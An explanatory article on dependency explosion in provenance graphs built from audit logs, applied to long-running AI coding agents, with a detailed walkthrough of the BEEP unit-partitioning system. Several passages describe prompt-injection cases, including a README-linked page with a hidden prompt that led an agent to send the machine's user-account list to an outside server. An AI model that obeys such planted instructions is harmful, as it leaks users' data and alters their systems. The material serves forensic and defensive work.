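# Dependency explosion in provenance graphs of long-running AI agents

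## Provenance graphs and how an agent program appears in them

A provenance graph is a record of how information could have moved through a computer. Its nodes are processes (running programs), files and network connections. Each edge stands for one recorded operation, such as a process reading a file, and points in the direction the information could have moved. Security investigators use these graphs after a break-in. They follow the edges back from a file that should not be there to the download it came from, or forward from the download to whatever it touched. In *Backtracking Intrusions*, King and Chen described BackTracker, an early system of this kind, and ran it on real attacks against honeypots, machines that researchers set up for intruders to break into. Interest grew slowly at first. In *SoK*, a 2023 survey of the field, Inam, Chen and colleagues counted as many papers on system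 auditing at the main conferences in 2018 alone as in 2004 to 2014 combined.

When a program runs for a long time, its provenance graph links each output to all the inputs that came before it, and most of those links are false. Researchers call this dependency explosion, or dependence explosion. Since the BEEP system, the usual remedy has been to divide a process's execution into smaller pieces called units. AI agents that work on a computer for hours are also long-running programs, so anyone who wants to trace or undo their actions faces the same problem.

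### From system calls to a graph

A program has to make a system call to open a file or send data over the network. A system call is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux, `openat` opens a file, `read` and `write` move data, `connect` opens a network connection, `fork` creates a new process and `execve` loads a program into a process. The kernel is a good place to log these requests because they all pass through it. Most operating systems now include a logging facility for this, such as the Linux Audit Subsystem or Event Tracing for Windows. As Inam and colleagues describe it, the Linux version writes a log entry only when a system call matches one of its configured rules.

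*Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines an event as a record with four parts: an operation, the subject that performs it, the object it acts on and a time. Here is an invented log of five such events, in which someone downloads and runs an installation script.

| Time | Subject | Operation | Object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
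| 1 | `curl` | receive | 203.0.113.7 |
| 2 | `curl` | write | `install.sh` |
| 3 | `bash` | read | `install.sh` |
| 4 | `bash` | write | `app.conf` |
| 5 | `bash` | read | `notes.txt` |

The graph built from the log has one node for each distinct subject or object and one edge for each event. Edges point in the direction the data flows, so a write gives an edge from the process to the file, and a read gives an edge from the file to the process, even though the process is the subject in both cases.

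```
203.0.113.7 --1--> curl --2--> install.sh --3--> bash --4--> app.conf


^


|


5


|


notes.txt
```

Two nodes can have several edges between them, each for a different time or operation. A graph also has an edge from a parent process to each child it creates, though this small example leaves those edges out. Some papers draw the arrows the other way, from effect to cause. Inam and colleagues do so in their illustration of an Apache web server answering a single request. Even that graph has four processes, two files and a network address. One of the files is the standard C library, which nearly every program on the machine loads.

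Li and colleagues define one event as dependent on another if the earlier event ends at the node where the later one begins. For events *e*₁ = (*u*₁, *v*₁, *t*₁) and *e*₂ = (*u*₂, *v*₂, *t*₂), *e*₂ depends on *e*₁ if *v*₁ = *u*₂ and *t*₁ < *t*₂. For reads to fit this definition, *u* and *v* have to stand for the start and end of the arrow, not for subject and object. A path is a possible route for information only if the times increase along it.

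### Backward and forward queries

A backward query starts from a file or event and finds everything that may have influenced it. In the example, the only edge into `app.conf` is event 4, from `bash`. The search then follows the edges into `bash` that are earlier than time 4. This includes event 3 but excludes event 5, so `notes.txt` is not an ancestor of `app.conf`, because `bash` read it after event 4. From `install.sh`, the search follows event 2 to `curl` and then event 1 to the network address, where the local record ends.

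A forward query starts from an input and finds everything it may have influenced. From 203.0.113.7 it reaches `curl`, `install.sh`, `bash` and `app.conf`. From `notes.txt` it reaches `bash` at time 5 and nothing after that.

Someone who wants to undo an agent's changes needs both backward and forward queries. Suppose a user finds a strange line in a deployment script that a coding agent edited the day before. A backward query from the script might lead to a web page with hidden instructions in it. Restoring only the script may not be enough, because the same page may also have led the agent to change a test, add a scheduled job or upload a file somewhere. Only a forward query from the page would find those actions, and the user needs the backward query first to identify the page.

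Coding agents have an undo function. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, copies a file's contents before each edit so that the user can rewind to an earlier state. Rewinding selects edits by time rather than by cause, so it removes good edits made after the chosen point along with bad ones. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, checkpoints cover only file changes, a restore skips symlinked and hard-linked files, and actions on remote databases, APIs and deployments cannot be checkpointed. A forward query cannot reverse a remote action either, but it can list the outgoing connections that somebody has to follow up by hand.

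### The agent loop

An agent of this kind consists of a language model, which usually runs on a provider's servers, and an agent runtime, an ordinary program on the user's machine. (Vendors often call the runtime a harness.) The model produces text and nothing else; the runtime does all the acting. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent:

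1. The runtime puts together a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the tools on offer, a note on the local environment (the working directory and the shell) and the user's request.
2. The runtime sends the prompt over HTTP to the provider's server, and the model generates a response.
3. The response is either a final message to the user or a tool call, meaning a request for one action. In Bolin's example the call names the `shell` tool and gives it the command `cat README.md`, which prints the contents of that file.
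4. The runtime carries out the command and collects the output.
5. The runtime appends the tool call and its output to the prompt and returns to step 2.

The loop ends when a response contains a message and no tool call. Until then, each new prompt repeats the previous one exactly and adds new text at the end. The provider lets a request refer to an earlier response instead of resending it, but Bolin explains that Codex does not use this option, so every request contains the whole conversation. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The context window, the text that the model receives at each call, has a maximum size, so when the conversation passes a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

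Claude Code works in the same way. In Anthropic's example, a user asks it to fix failing tests, and the agent might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again, using each result to choose the next step. The runtime also writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file in the user's home directory. This file is separate from the kernel's audit log and records the tool calls, but not the system calls they trigger.

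### What the operating system can record of an agent

An audit log has entry types for processes, files and connections, but none for tool calls or a model's decisions. How an agent appears in the log depends on which process does the work. Anthropic's 2026 documentation for Claude Code is fairly specific about this.

| Activity | Process that does it | How long that process lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
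| Requests to the model | Claude Code itself | the session |
| Read, Edit and WebFetch tools | Claude Code itself | the session |
| A Bash command | a new child process and its descendants | usually until the command ends |
| A local tool server | a separate process | can span many tool calls |
| A language server (reports type errors after edits) | a separate process | can span many tool calls |

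The central node is the runtime, a single process that runs for the whole session. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* states that built-in tools such as Read, Edit and WebFetch run inside the Claude Code process. If the agent reads forty files with the Read tool and edits three, the graph has forty edges into the runtime node and three out of it.

Each Bash command, by contrast, runs in a separate process, according to Anthropic's reference page for the built-in tools. Environment variables set by one command don't persist to the next, although a change of working directory can. Most of these child processes are short-lived. A foreground command has a default time limit of two minutes, and the agent can request up to ten. But a command that reaches its limit normally moves to the background instead of stopping, and the agent can also start a development server in the background and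 keep working while it runs.

The runtime streams a shell command's output to a working file and, when the command finishes, reads the file back, up to 30,000 characters by default. Reading a file can therefore leave two different traces in the graph, even though the same text ends up in the context window. If the agent reads `README.md` with the Read tool, the graph has an edge from `README.md` straight to the runtime. If it runs `cat README.md` in the shell, a child process reads `README.md`, its output goes to the working file, and the runtime reads the working file.

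This runtime starts a new process for each command, but some other agents don't. For developers who build their own agent on Anthropic's API, Anthropic's *Bash tool* prescribes keeping a single `bash` process alive across tool calls, so that variables and the working directory persist. In a graph of that agent, the shell is a second long-lived node next to the runtime.

Tool servers add more long-lived nodes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a convention for connecting outside tools to an agent. In its simplest form, the runtime launches the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. The same server can answer a series of unrelated requests. Anthropic's page on the Bash sandbox lists other processes that Claude Code starts, including hooks (commands that users attach to events in the session), plugin monitors and small helper commands.

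The runtime also connects to the model provider. Anthropic says that the user's prompts and the files Claude reads go to its API or to another provider that the user has configured. The model runs there, so that is where the text of a README leads to a decision to edit a file. An ordinary audit log shows only that the runtime sent some bytes to an address and received some back, and the traffic is encrypted. WebFetch makes the activity a little harder to interpret. For most pages, it passes the content to a separate model call and returns only the answer to the main conversation, so a single tool call can involve two remote parties, both attached to the same process node in the graph.

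*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records both an agent's model traffic and its system activity using eBPF, a facility for running small, checked programs inside the Linux kernel. It follows `fork` and `execve` to build a tree of the agent's processes, logs file opens and network connections, and hooks into the encryption library to read the model traffic unencrypted. In one test, an agent was told to download and build a C project whose README pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt, and it ended up sending the system's list of user accounts to an outside server. The tool recorded 521 events during this test and merged them into 37. It slowed three Claude Code tasks by an average of 2.9%, though that figure comes from only three runs of each task with the tool and three without it.

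### False and missed dependencies

An edge or path in the graph means that information could have flowed, and a graph can be wrong about this in two directions.

A false dependency is an edge or path along which no information that mattered flowed. If events 4 and 5 in the example were swapped, so that `bash` read `notes.txt` before writing `app.conf`, the graph would have a path from the notes to the configuration file. But the script might only have printed the notes on the screen and taken every setting from somewhere else. The log would not show whether this happened, because it records that the read came first but not what `bash` did with the contents. Li and colleagues likewise note that two events can satisfy their own definition with no data or control flow between them.

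A missed dependency is a real influence that the graph does not show. If the audit rules had not covered event 3, a backward query from `app.conf` would stop at `bash` and miss the download. More realistically, someone might configure the audit system to ignore temporary directories because they produce so many entries. If Claude Code's working files are in one of those directories, the graph loses the path by which shell output returns to the runtime. The edge from parent to child cannot replace that path because it points away from the runtime.

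A reasonable test of whether an input mattered is whether the output would have been different if the input had been different. Logs don't record this directly. The test is for influence, which *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of provenance in AI agents, distinguishes from justification. The survey notes that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting anything. Influence is the relation to follow when undoing changes, because an edit can come from a planted instruction even though the instruction is a bad reason for it.

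A false dependency wastes an investigator's time, and if the graph drives an automatic undo, the undo also reverts legitimate work. A missed dependency leaves a planted file in place while the user believes the machine is clean. The two errors have to be measured together, since a method could avoid all false dependencies by drawing no edges, or avoid missing any real ones by linking everything to everything. An evaluation of a method that removes false dependencies therefore has to report how many real ones the method also removed.

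## Why a long-running process makes every output depend on every input

An audit log does not show what a process did with the data it read, so people who build provenance graphs from the log usually assume, conservatively, that an output may depend on every input the same process received earlier. *Lprov* (Wang, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a user who opens Firefox, browses ten websites and downloads malware from one of them. A backward query from the malware returns all ten sites, and nine of those dependencies are false.

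The rule does little harm when a program runs briefly. A compiler that reads a source file and its headers, writes an object file and exits has probably used most of what it read. *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu), which introduced BEEP, attributes the problem to long-running programs that process many unrelated inputs, such as a mail client that handles a whole day's email in one process.

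For a single process, it is easy to count the dependencies that the rule implies. Take each write, count the reads that came before it, and add up the counts:

*D* = Σ *R*(*w*), summed over all writes *w*

Here *R*(*w*) is the number of reads the process made before the write *w*. Each read adds a dependency to every later write, so when a process keeps reading and writing, its dependencies grow much faster than its log entries.

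### A 200-step session

Suppose an agent runs 200 shell commands. Each command reads three files and then writes one, and no file appears twice. For simplicity, we first treat the agent and its commands as one process.

The write in step 1 has three reads before it, the write in step 2 has six, and the write in step 200 has 600. Counting every earlier read as a dependency gives 3 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 3 × 200 × 201 / 2 = 60,300 dependencies. If each write really depends only on the three files its own command read, 600 of these are real, or about 1%. A backward query from the last file returns 600 input files, 597 of which are irrelevant. A forward query from a file the agent read in step 1 returns all 200 output files, although only one depends on it.

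With *n* steps, *r* reads per step and one write per step, the rule implies *rn*(*n* + 1)/2 dependencies, of which *rn* are real. The real share is therefore 2/(*n* + 1), which does not depend on the number of reads per step and roughly halves each time the number of steps doubles.

The figure of 600 is itself an optimistic assumption. An agent that reads a project's README in step 3 may well use it in step 90, because the text can still be in the model's context window. The true number of dependencies in a session like this would be between 600 and 60,300, and the audit log isn't enough to narrow that range.

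### Why short-lived child processes don't prevent it

Since Claude Code runs each shell command in its own, usually short-lived process, the problem might seem solved: a process that reads three files, writes one and exits is already a small, tidy node. But the command's output goes back to the runtime, and the runtime starts the next command. Together these two links join all the commands into one history:

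```
a.txt --> command 1 --> working file --> runtime --> command 2 --> b.txt
```

The times increase along this path, so `a.txt` counts as an ancestor of `b.txt` even though command 2 never opened it. Each step of the 200-step session adds seven edges to the graph: one from the runtime to the new process, three for the reads, one for the output file, and two for the path through the working file back to the runtime. The resulting 1,400 edges still connect 60,300 pairs of input and output files, the same number as if a single process had done everything.

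An investigator can't simply delete the edge from parent to child, because the child process receives data from its parent. It starts with a copy of the parent's memory. Loading a different program replaces that copy, but the command line and environment variables still come from the parent. In an agent, an earlier input is likely to affect the child through the command line. For example, if a web page read in step 10 causes the model to run a harmful command in step 11, the page's influence reaches the new process through the text of that command.

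Some long-running programs also start a child process for each job, but with little or none of this difficulty. Lee and colleagues describe how `sshd`, the server program for remote logins, creates a new process for each connection. The child handles the connection and exits, while the parent goes back to waiting for the next one. An agent runtime, by contrast, collects the child's results because the model needs them to choose the next step. A long-lived shell or tool server that handles many tool calls also accumulates its own history.

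### How large agent sessions are

Two hundred tool calls is a long session, but people do run sessions of that length. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers. The median session had 25 tool calls, but a small number of very long sessions raised the mean to 101.4. The 90th percentile was 176 calls, and the 99th was 1,438. The logs come from the research group's own daily work, so other users' sessions may look different.

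The table below applies the invented pattern of three reads and one write to sessions of these lengths. Real tool calls vary widely, so the table only gives a sense of scale.

| Tool calls | Place in Zhu and colleagues' data | Dependencies under the rule | Dependencies within a step | Real share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | median | 975 | 75 | 7.7% |
| 176 | 90th percentile | 46,728 | 528 | 1.1% |
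| 200 | (the invented session) | 60,300 | 600 | 1.0% |
| 1,438 | 99th percentile | 3,103,923 | 4,314 | 0.14% |

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa et al., 2026) is a much larger collection, with 635,886 sessions of cloud-based agents from public GitHub repositories. Sessions with a log averaged 45.6 tool calls, of which 39.9% were file operations and 37.4% were shell commands. Each session is one execution of the agent in a fresh sandbox, so it is closer to what Zhu and colleagues call a request, which averaged 10.8 calls in their data. The fresh sandbox also limits dependency explosion somewhat, because each execution starts new processes with no history, although the files on the branch carry over.

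Other counts from 2026 are similar. *TraceDance* (2026) reports averages of 52.4 tool calls per session for Claude Code and 22.2 for OpenClaw, another agent. In *TensorBench* (2026), a coding benchmark, successful runs took about 46 calls with Claude 4.6 and 123 with Qwen3. But benchmarks often use shorter tasks. *AgentPProf* (2026) reports averages of 8 to 52 operations for the benchmark runs in its evaluation, and uses 42 sessions from a developer's workstation to cover long ones. With eight steps, the formula gives 22% as the share of dependencies that are real, so such short runs are a much easier test of a method for removing false dependencies than a long working session.

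An agent also reads and writes more than its tool calls show. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola et al., 2026) recorded the system calls and network traffic of Codex and all its child processes. In one 15-step run, where the task was to find fabricated entries in a bibliography, the paper's counts add up to about 109 commands, 30 file accesses and 261 network connections. In one step, which the agent's own log recorded as a single action, a short Python script made 35 connections to look up seven titles in Crossref, a database of publications.

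That run averages two file accesses per step, so the example of three reads and a write is not far off. But it also averages 17 connections per step, and each can bring in data that, under the rule, counts as an input to everything afterwards. The amount of activity also varies between runs. Two other runs of the same task with the same model used about 32 and 57 commands, and all three runs passed the tests.

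Bühler and colleagues compare runs by drawing each one as a star. A single node in the middle represents the agent and all its child processes, with an edge to every command, file and host. This works well for finding differences between runs, but an investigator can't tell from a star which input led to which output. The conservative rule reduces a long session to much the same shape, except that it keeps the order of events.

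### How the history spreads through shared files

False dependencies can also spread from one process to another through a file that both use. Lee and colleagues found an example when they logged a volunteer's computer for 24 hours. In the thirteenth hour, a colleague playing the attacker broke in through a vulnerable file-transfer server, obtained a shell with full privileges and installed a backdoor. To hide what he had done, he then edited `.bash_history`, the file where the `bash` shell keeps a user's past commands.

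A backward query from the backdoor worked well even with the ordinary audit log. None of the processes between the break-in and the backdoor had run for long, so the graph was small and led straight to the cause. The forward query, meant to find everything the attacker had affected, returned far too much. `bash` reads `.bash_history` when it starts, and the attack had altered that file. Each time the volunteer logged in afterward, the new shell read it, and the rule then made the shell, every program it started and every file those programs touched depend on the attacker.

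| Graph from the forward query | Processes | Files | Edges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary audit log | 348 | 512 | 2,135 |
| After BEEP's partitioning | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The large graph included the volunteer's compilers, text editors and web browser. The small graph, which BEEP obtained by splitting each process at its main loop, contained one affected file, `.bash_history` itself. The part of `bash` that read the history passed nothing to the parts that started other programs. If the volunteer had pressed the up arrow and rerun a command that the attacker had planted in the history, one of the dependencies in the large graph would have been real.

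The case was extreme, but the same log contained many milder ones. Lee and colleagues picked 100 files at random and ran a backward query from each. For 74 of them, the graph from the ordinary log was more than ten times as large as BEEP's. On average, the ordinary log's graph had 786 edges and BEEP's had 67.

Coding agents often use files of this kind. Git, for example, keeps a file called `.git/index` that most of its commands read and many rewrite. Suppose one agent session commits a change on Monday and an unrelated session makes a commit in the same repository on Tuesday. The rule now links everything the first session read before its commit to everything the second session writes after its own.

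Network connections can have the same effect between machines. Liu, Bao and colleagues (2024), whose system *HADES* traces attacks across a company's Windows network, warn that joining two machines' graphs whenever one connects to the other produces many false dependencies.

### Dependency explosion and log volume

Dependency explosion is a different problem from the size of audit logs, which is also serious. In *Lprov*, Wang and colleagues counted about 753,000 system calls when a user opened Firefox, visited the New York Times homepage and clicked the headline. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that a bank with 20,000 machines produces about 70 petabytes of logs a year. Saito (2025), in *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance*, writes that dependency analysis can produce graphs with over a million edges, and lists log size as one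 cause of dependency explosion, alongside overly simple rules for linking events.

The two problems need different remedies. A program might read one configuration file and then append a million lines to a report. The log would be enormous, but all the writes would describe the same link between two files, so a tool could merge them into a single edge without losing anything. The 200-step agent session has only 1,400 edges, which would fit in a small text file. Removing duplicates would not help there, because each edge is different and records something that happened, and only the paths the edges form are misleading.

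BEEP illustrates the difference because it adds log entries to mark where each unit begins. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the log grew by about 12% on average, while the resulting graphs shrank.

It is harder to say how large a graph an investigator can work through. Lee and colleagues' threshold of ten times is relative to BEEP's own output, and they did not test it on investigators. Saito's approach removed frequent, harmless activity, which cut the search space by up to about 52%. The same cut to a graph of a million edges would leave around 480,000, still far too many to inspect by hand.

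### Why investigators keep the rule

The graph contains many false dependencies, but the audit log gives no safe way to choose which edges to delete. Lee and colleagues show how several plausible shortcuts fail.

One shortcut is to link each write only to the most recent read. This failed when tested on a staged attack in which a user clicked a link in a phishing email and Firefox downloaded a backdoor. Firefox had 225 connections in the graph, and the one closest in time to the file's creation was to Google. Firefox queues file writes and carries them out later, so 21 harmless connections were active between the visit to the malicious page and the write.

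TASER, an earlier system for recovering from break-ins, splits a process's history at each network read and treats the segments as unrelated. On the same attack, this reduced the graph from 354 edges to 145. It also removed the link between the download and the page it came from, because Firefox handled them in different threads. A backward query from the backdoor would therefore no longer have reached the phishing email that started the attack, even though the smaller graph looked more precise.

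Excluding files that cause dependency explosion is also risky. Leaving out `.bash_history` would probably have prevented the explosion in the 24-hour test, but it would have hidden the attacker's change to that file. Lee and colleagues point out that attackers could pass information through any configuration or log file they expect an investigator to exclude.

Even a more principled way of dividing a process can lose real dependencies. Programs usually load their shared libraries (code that several programs use) at startup, before the main loop begins. Wang and colleagues note in *Lprov* that tools which divide a process at its main loop therefore don't show that a unit's output depends on these libraries, even when an attacker has replaced one.

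Instead of guessing, taint tracking looks inside the process and follows data from one instruction to the next. Li and colleagues put the overhead of fine-grained collection at 2 to 10 times, which is a lot for a machine in everyday use. Taint tracking also has trouble when a value affects the result without being copied into it, as when a program uses the value to choose an entry in a table. With an agent, a taint tracker on the user's machine also cannot follow data through the model, which runs on the provider's servers.

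## Splitting a process at its event loop: BEEP

BEEP is a compromise between ordinary audit logging and taint tracking. It adds log entries at a few places in a program so an investigator can tell where one job ends and the next begins. Lee and colleagues show why this is needed with the staged phishing attack in which the connection nearest in time led to Google.

In that 29-minute case, a user keeps an email program (Pine) and Firefox open, receives 14 emails and visits 11 websites. One email links to a malicious page. The user clicks the link, and Firefox downloads a file called `blackhole`, which runs and opens a backdoor. An administrator later notices an unfamiliar process and runs a backward query from it.

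The query runs into dependency explosion twice, at Firefox and at Pine. Any of Firefox's 225 connections could have supplied the file. The query also traces back from Firefox to Pine, because clicking the link made Pine start a second, short-lived Firefox process that only passed the address to the one already open. Pine has also read the other emails, each of which arrived through its own chain of mail-delivery processes. An administrator who guessed that the attack came by email would still have to work out which email.

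### Shortcuts that fail on the phishing case

Timestamps don't help, because Firefox delays its file writes. Giving each thread (one of several streams of execution inside a process) its own node doesn't solve the problem either. One Firefox thread loads the page and another writes the file, so the file would lose its link to the page. Threads can also create false dependencies, because Firefox and Apache reuse pooled threads for unrelated jobs, so each thread builds up a history just as a process does.

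A third shortcut uses file offsets (positions within a file) and links two processes through a file only if they accessed the same part of it. This removes no links in the phishing case, because Pine reads each message in full and Firefox and the shell both handle the whole of `blackhole`.

TASER's intervals are the closest of these to BEEP's units. In *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System*, Goel, Po and colleagues (2005) define them so that a process that receives data from remote machines switches to another interval when it reads from a different remote socket (its end of a network connection). Every other process has one interval for its lifetime. Pine reads its mail from files, so TASER never divides it and treats all the emails as one history. TASER does divide Firefox, but in the wrong place, so it loses the phishing email. Goel and colleagues designed the rule with servers in mind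 and acknowledge that relaxed rules like this one can miss an attacker's operations.

Lee and colleagues compared the graphs that these methods produce:

| Method | Processes | Files | Connections | Edges | Includes the phishing email? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linux audit log | 51 | 15 | 251 | 354 | yes, among all the others |
| File offsets | 51 | 15 | 251 | 354 | yes, among all the others |
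| Socket intervals (TASER) | 50 | 14 | 39 | 145 | no |
| BEEP | 10 | 2 | 6 | 23 | yes, and no other email |

The 23 edges in BEEP's graph lead from the trojan to the malicious page, then to the file containing the phishing email and the connections that delivered it.

### Event loops in long-running programs

Programmers tend to build long-running programs around an event loop, which waits for an event such as a network request or a key press, handles it, and goes back to waiting. BEEP treats each iteration of the loop as a unit.

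Lee and colleagues found an event loop in all 94 of the popular open-source Linux programs they examined. Of these, 51 were servers and 43 were programs with a user interface, including browsers, text editors, video players and shells. In 12 of the interface programs, the loop was in a shared library such as GTK+ or Qt rather than in the program's own code.

The survey shows that the loops exist, but an iteration is a useful unit only if it corresponds to a separate job. Lee and colleagues looked more closely at 14 of the programs and found three arrangements. In the text-based browser w3m, one iteration handles one user request from start to finish. In `sshd`, each iteration hands its connection to a child process. The child has no event loop, so BEEP treats the whole child as one unit and links it to the parent's iteration through the `fork` call.

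The version of Apache studied in the BEEP paper divides the work between threads. A listener thread accepts a connection, puts a description of it in a queue and waits for the next one. A worker thread takes the description from the queue and answers the request. Each thread has its own event loop, so one web request involves at least two units. An investigator who sees only the worker's unit can't tell where the request came from. BEEP therefore has to find both the loops and the links between their iterations.

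### Finding the loops

BEEP works on binaries, which are compiled programs without their source code. It is hard to tell from a binary alone which loops handle events, so BEEP monitors training runs, in which someone uses the program normally. The monitoring makes the program run 10 to 200 times slower. Lee and colleagues used one to three training runs per program, covering its most common uses.

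During these runs, BEEP logs the start and end of every loop iteration and every system call. It keeps a loop if it meets two conditions:

1. The loop is at the top level of the program, or directly inside a loop that is.
2. The body of the loop makes system calls that receive input or produce output.

The second condition removes loops that parse the command line, set up memory or clean up at the end. Output alone satisfies the condition because a worker's loop may take all its jobs from a queue in memory and never read from a file or the network.

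Pine shows why BEEP looks at two levels of loops. Pine's outer loop switches between the main menu and the list of emails, and each of these screens has its own event loop. A user who opens one email after another never leaves the inner loop. If BEEP divided Pine only at the outer loop, it would put all those emails into one unit, and a file saved from the second email would seem to depend on the first. Two levels were enough for all the programs in the study, although BEEP's users can change the setting.

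The two conditions eliminate nearly all loops:

| Program | All loops | Loops in the top two levels | Loops that BEEP uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox | 25,564 | 1,863 | 9 |
| Pine | 5,513 | 155 | 3 |
| Vim (a text editor) | 4,359 | 292 | 1 |
| Apache | 1,294 | 31 | 2 |
| `sshd` | 1,079 | 29 | 1 |

Firefox has nine because it has several types of thread, each with its own loop.

### Finding the links between units

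The audit log already records many dependences between units, such as when one unit writes a file that another reads, or when one unit creates a process. But it misses dependences through Apache's queue, because the queue is in memory and a program can read and write its own memory without making a system call. Of the 14 programs, Apache, Firefox, Vim and Transmission (a file-sharing program) pass work between units through memory.

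Recording every memory access that crosses a unit boundary would bring back dependency explosion. Apache also keeps a log buffer in memory, where it collects messages about finished requests before writing them to disk. To add a message, a worker reads how full the buffer is and then updates that figure, which the next worker reads in turn. Data therefore passes from each unit to the next, but it only concerns the state of the buffer. If BEEP recorded these accesses as links, every request would depend on all earlier requests.

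Lee and colleagues call the links through the queue "workflow dependences" and the links through the log buffer "low-level dependences". BEEP distinguishes them by how the program uses heap objects, which are blocks of memory it allocates while running. Apache creates a new heap object for each request, but all requests share the log buffer.

BEEP applies the test to individual instructions. During training, it records which heap objects each instruction in an event loop reads or writes, and in which unit. It keeps an instruction only if the instruction accesses different objects in different units, never the same object in more than one unit, and those objects carry data from one unit to another.

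Here is the simplified Apache example from the paper, with two iterations of each loop:

| Instruction | Object in the loop's first unit | Object in its second unit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listener `0x1`, read | log buffer | log buffer | discard |
| Listener `0x2`, write | request A | request B | keep |
| Listener `0x3`, write | log buffer | log buffer | discard |
| Worker `0x10`, read | log buffer | log buffer | discard |
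| Worker `0x11`, read | request A | request B | keep |
| Worker `0x12`, write | log buffer | log buffer | discard |
| Worker `0x13`, write | statistics | statistics | discard |

The listener and the worker both access request A, but through different instructions, and each instruction accesses it in only one unit. The request therefore passes the test, so BEEP can link the unit that accepted it to the unit that answered it.

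Often, several of the remaining instructions access different fields of the same object. If they always occur together, BEEP keeps only the first. In Apache, 67 instructions accessed heap objects in a way that could link units. Of these, 31 passed the test and 2 remained after this step. For Firefox, the numbers were 671, 12 and 2.

The test is based on how a program shares memory, not on what the memory contains, which is usually sensible but can be wrong. Lee and colleagues include caching among the low-level dependences that an investigator can ignore. But if a server caches a page that an attacker has altered and sends it to later visitors, those visitors' requests depend on the attacker's. An agent runtime that keeps its conversation in memory has a similar problem. The same instructions would probably read the same stored messages in each iteration, so BEEP would discard the link even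 though the messages determine what the agent does next.

### Marking the units and searching the log

Once BEEP has its list of loops and instructions, it rewrites the binary so that the program makes an extra system call at the start of each iteration and at each selected memory access. The call is `kill`, which normally sends a signal to a process. BEEP gives it special arguments that identify either the loop, iteration and nesting level, or the memory address. The kernel's audit system logs these calls in order with all the others, along with the ID of the process that made each one.

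A backward query then reads the log from end to beginning. It keeps a set of files, processes and connections whose origins it still has to find, and a set of memory addresses that relevant units have read. A unit becomes relevant if it acts on something in the first set or writes to an address in the second. The query then adds whatever that unit read before that point to the sets.

Lee and colleagues demonstrate the search on a 12-line log in which someone has found a suspicious file called `keylog`. The number after each operation identifies the process.

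```
 1  SOCK_RD    135   x.x.x.x:80
 2  MEM_WRT    135   0x401030
 3  UNIT       135   loop 1, iteration 2
 4  SOCK_RD    135   y.y.y.y:1020
 5  MEM_WRT    135   0x400360
 6  UNIT       135   loop 1, iteration 3
 7  FILE_RD    273   hosts
 8  MEM_RD     135   0x400360
 9  FORK       135   creates process 399
10  UNIT       135   loop 2, iteration 1
11  SOCK_RD    273   z.z.z.z:8080
12  FILE_WRT   399   keylog
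```

In this example, each UNIT line labels the events of process 135 just above it, so a search from the bottom reaches the line before those events.

1. Line 12 is the starting point. Process 399 wrote `keylog`, so the search now looks for the origin of process 399.
2. Line 11 concerns process 273, which has no connection to the file. The search skips it.
3. Line 10 shows that the next events from process 135 belong to loop 2, iteration 1.
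4. On line 9, that unit creates process 399, which makes the unit relevant.
5. On line 8, the same unit reads memory address `0x400360`. The search adds the address to its set and looks for the unit that wrote to it.
6. Line 7 again concerns process 273, and line 6 marks the start of a different unit, loop 1, iteration 3.
7. On line 5, this unit writes to `0x400360`, so it is relevant too.
8. On line 4, it reads from y.y.y.y, and the search adds that connection to the graph.
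9. Lines 3 to 1 belong to loop 1, iteration 2. Nothing relevant read the address that this unit wrote to, so the search leaves out its connection to x.x.x.x.

The finished graph is a single path:

```
y.y.y.y:1020 --> 135 --> 399 --> keylog
```

An ordinary backward query would also have returned x.x.x.x, since process 135 read from it before creating process 399. BEEP leaves it out because the log has no link from the unit that read from x.x.x.x to the other two units.

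Process 135 is still one node in the graph, but it now represents only the relevant parts of the process. The investigator doesn't see units or memory addresses. If a program has two levels of event loop, the user can choose which level the search uses. The outer loop gives a smaller graph, and the inner loop gives a more precise one. A forward query works similarly, starting from the beginning of the log.

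### How well it worked

Lee and colleagues tested BEEP on the volunteer's 24-hour log and on three staged attacks, including the phishing case and the one that altered `.bash_history`.

In the remaining attack, an insider steals information. An employee at the office opens three secret files in Vim, along with two web pages that the company's server publishes. Staff may view the secret files but can't copy them directly. The employee copies text from `secret_1` into one of the web pages, links to that page from the other, and downloads it at home that evening. When the company discovers the leak, its administrator wants to know which secret got out and who has it.

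In the ordinary graph, one Vim process read all three secret files and wrote both web pages, and the web server then answered 38 connections. Any of the secrets could have gone to any of the 38. Timestamps suggest `secret_3`, which the employee opened last but didn't copy. File offsets don't narrow the graph, because Vim reads and writes whole files even when the user changes one line. With TASER's intervals, the graph still has 51 edges.

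BEEP's graph has six edges, which lead from `secret_1` through Vim to the web page, and from there through the server to the employee's home address. This path relies on an inter-unit dependence, because the employee copied the text in one iteration of Vim's loop and pasted it in another. BEEP's test for such dependences has a weakness. Under the rule as the paper gives it, BEEP would have discarded this dependence if someone had pasted the same text twice during training, because the same instruction would have read the same object in two units.

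The backward queries from 100 random files, 74 of which showed dependency explosion, were a broader test. On average, BEEP's graphs had fewer nodes of every type as well as fewer edges:

| Average over 100 files | Ordinary audit log | BEEP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processes | 95.3 | 7.2 |
| Files | 188.3 | 18.1 |
| Connections | 201.1 | 10.9 |
| Edges | 786.0 | 67.3 |

The paper summarizes this as graphs 13.5 times smaller on average. The number of edges alone fell by a factor of 11.7.

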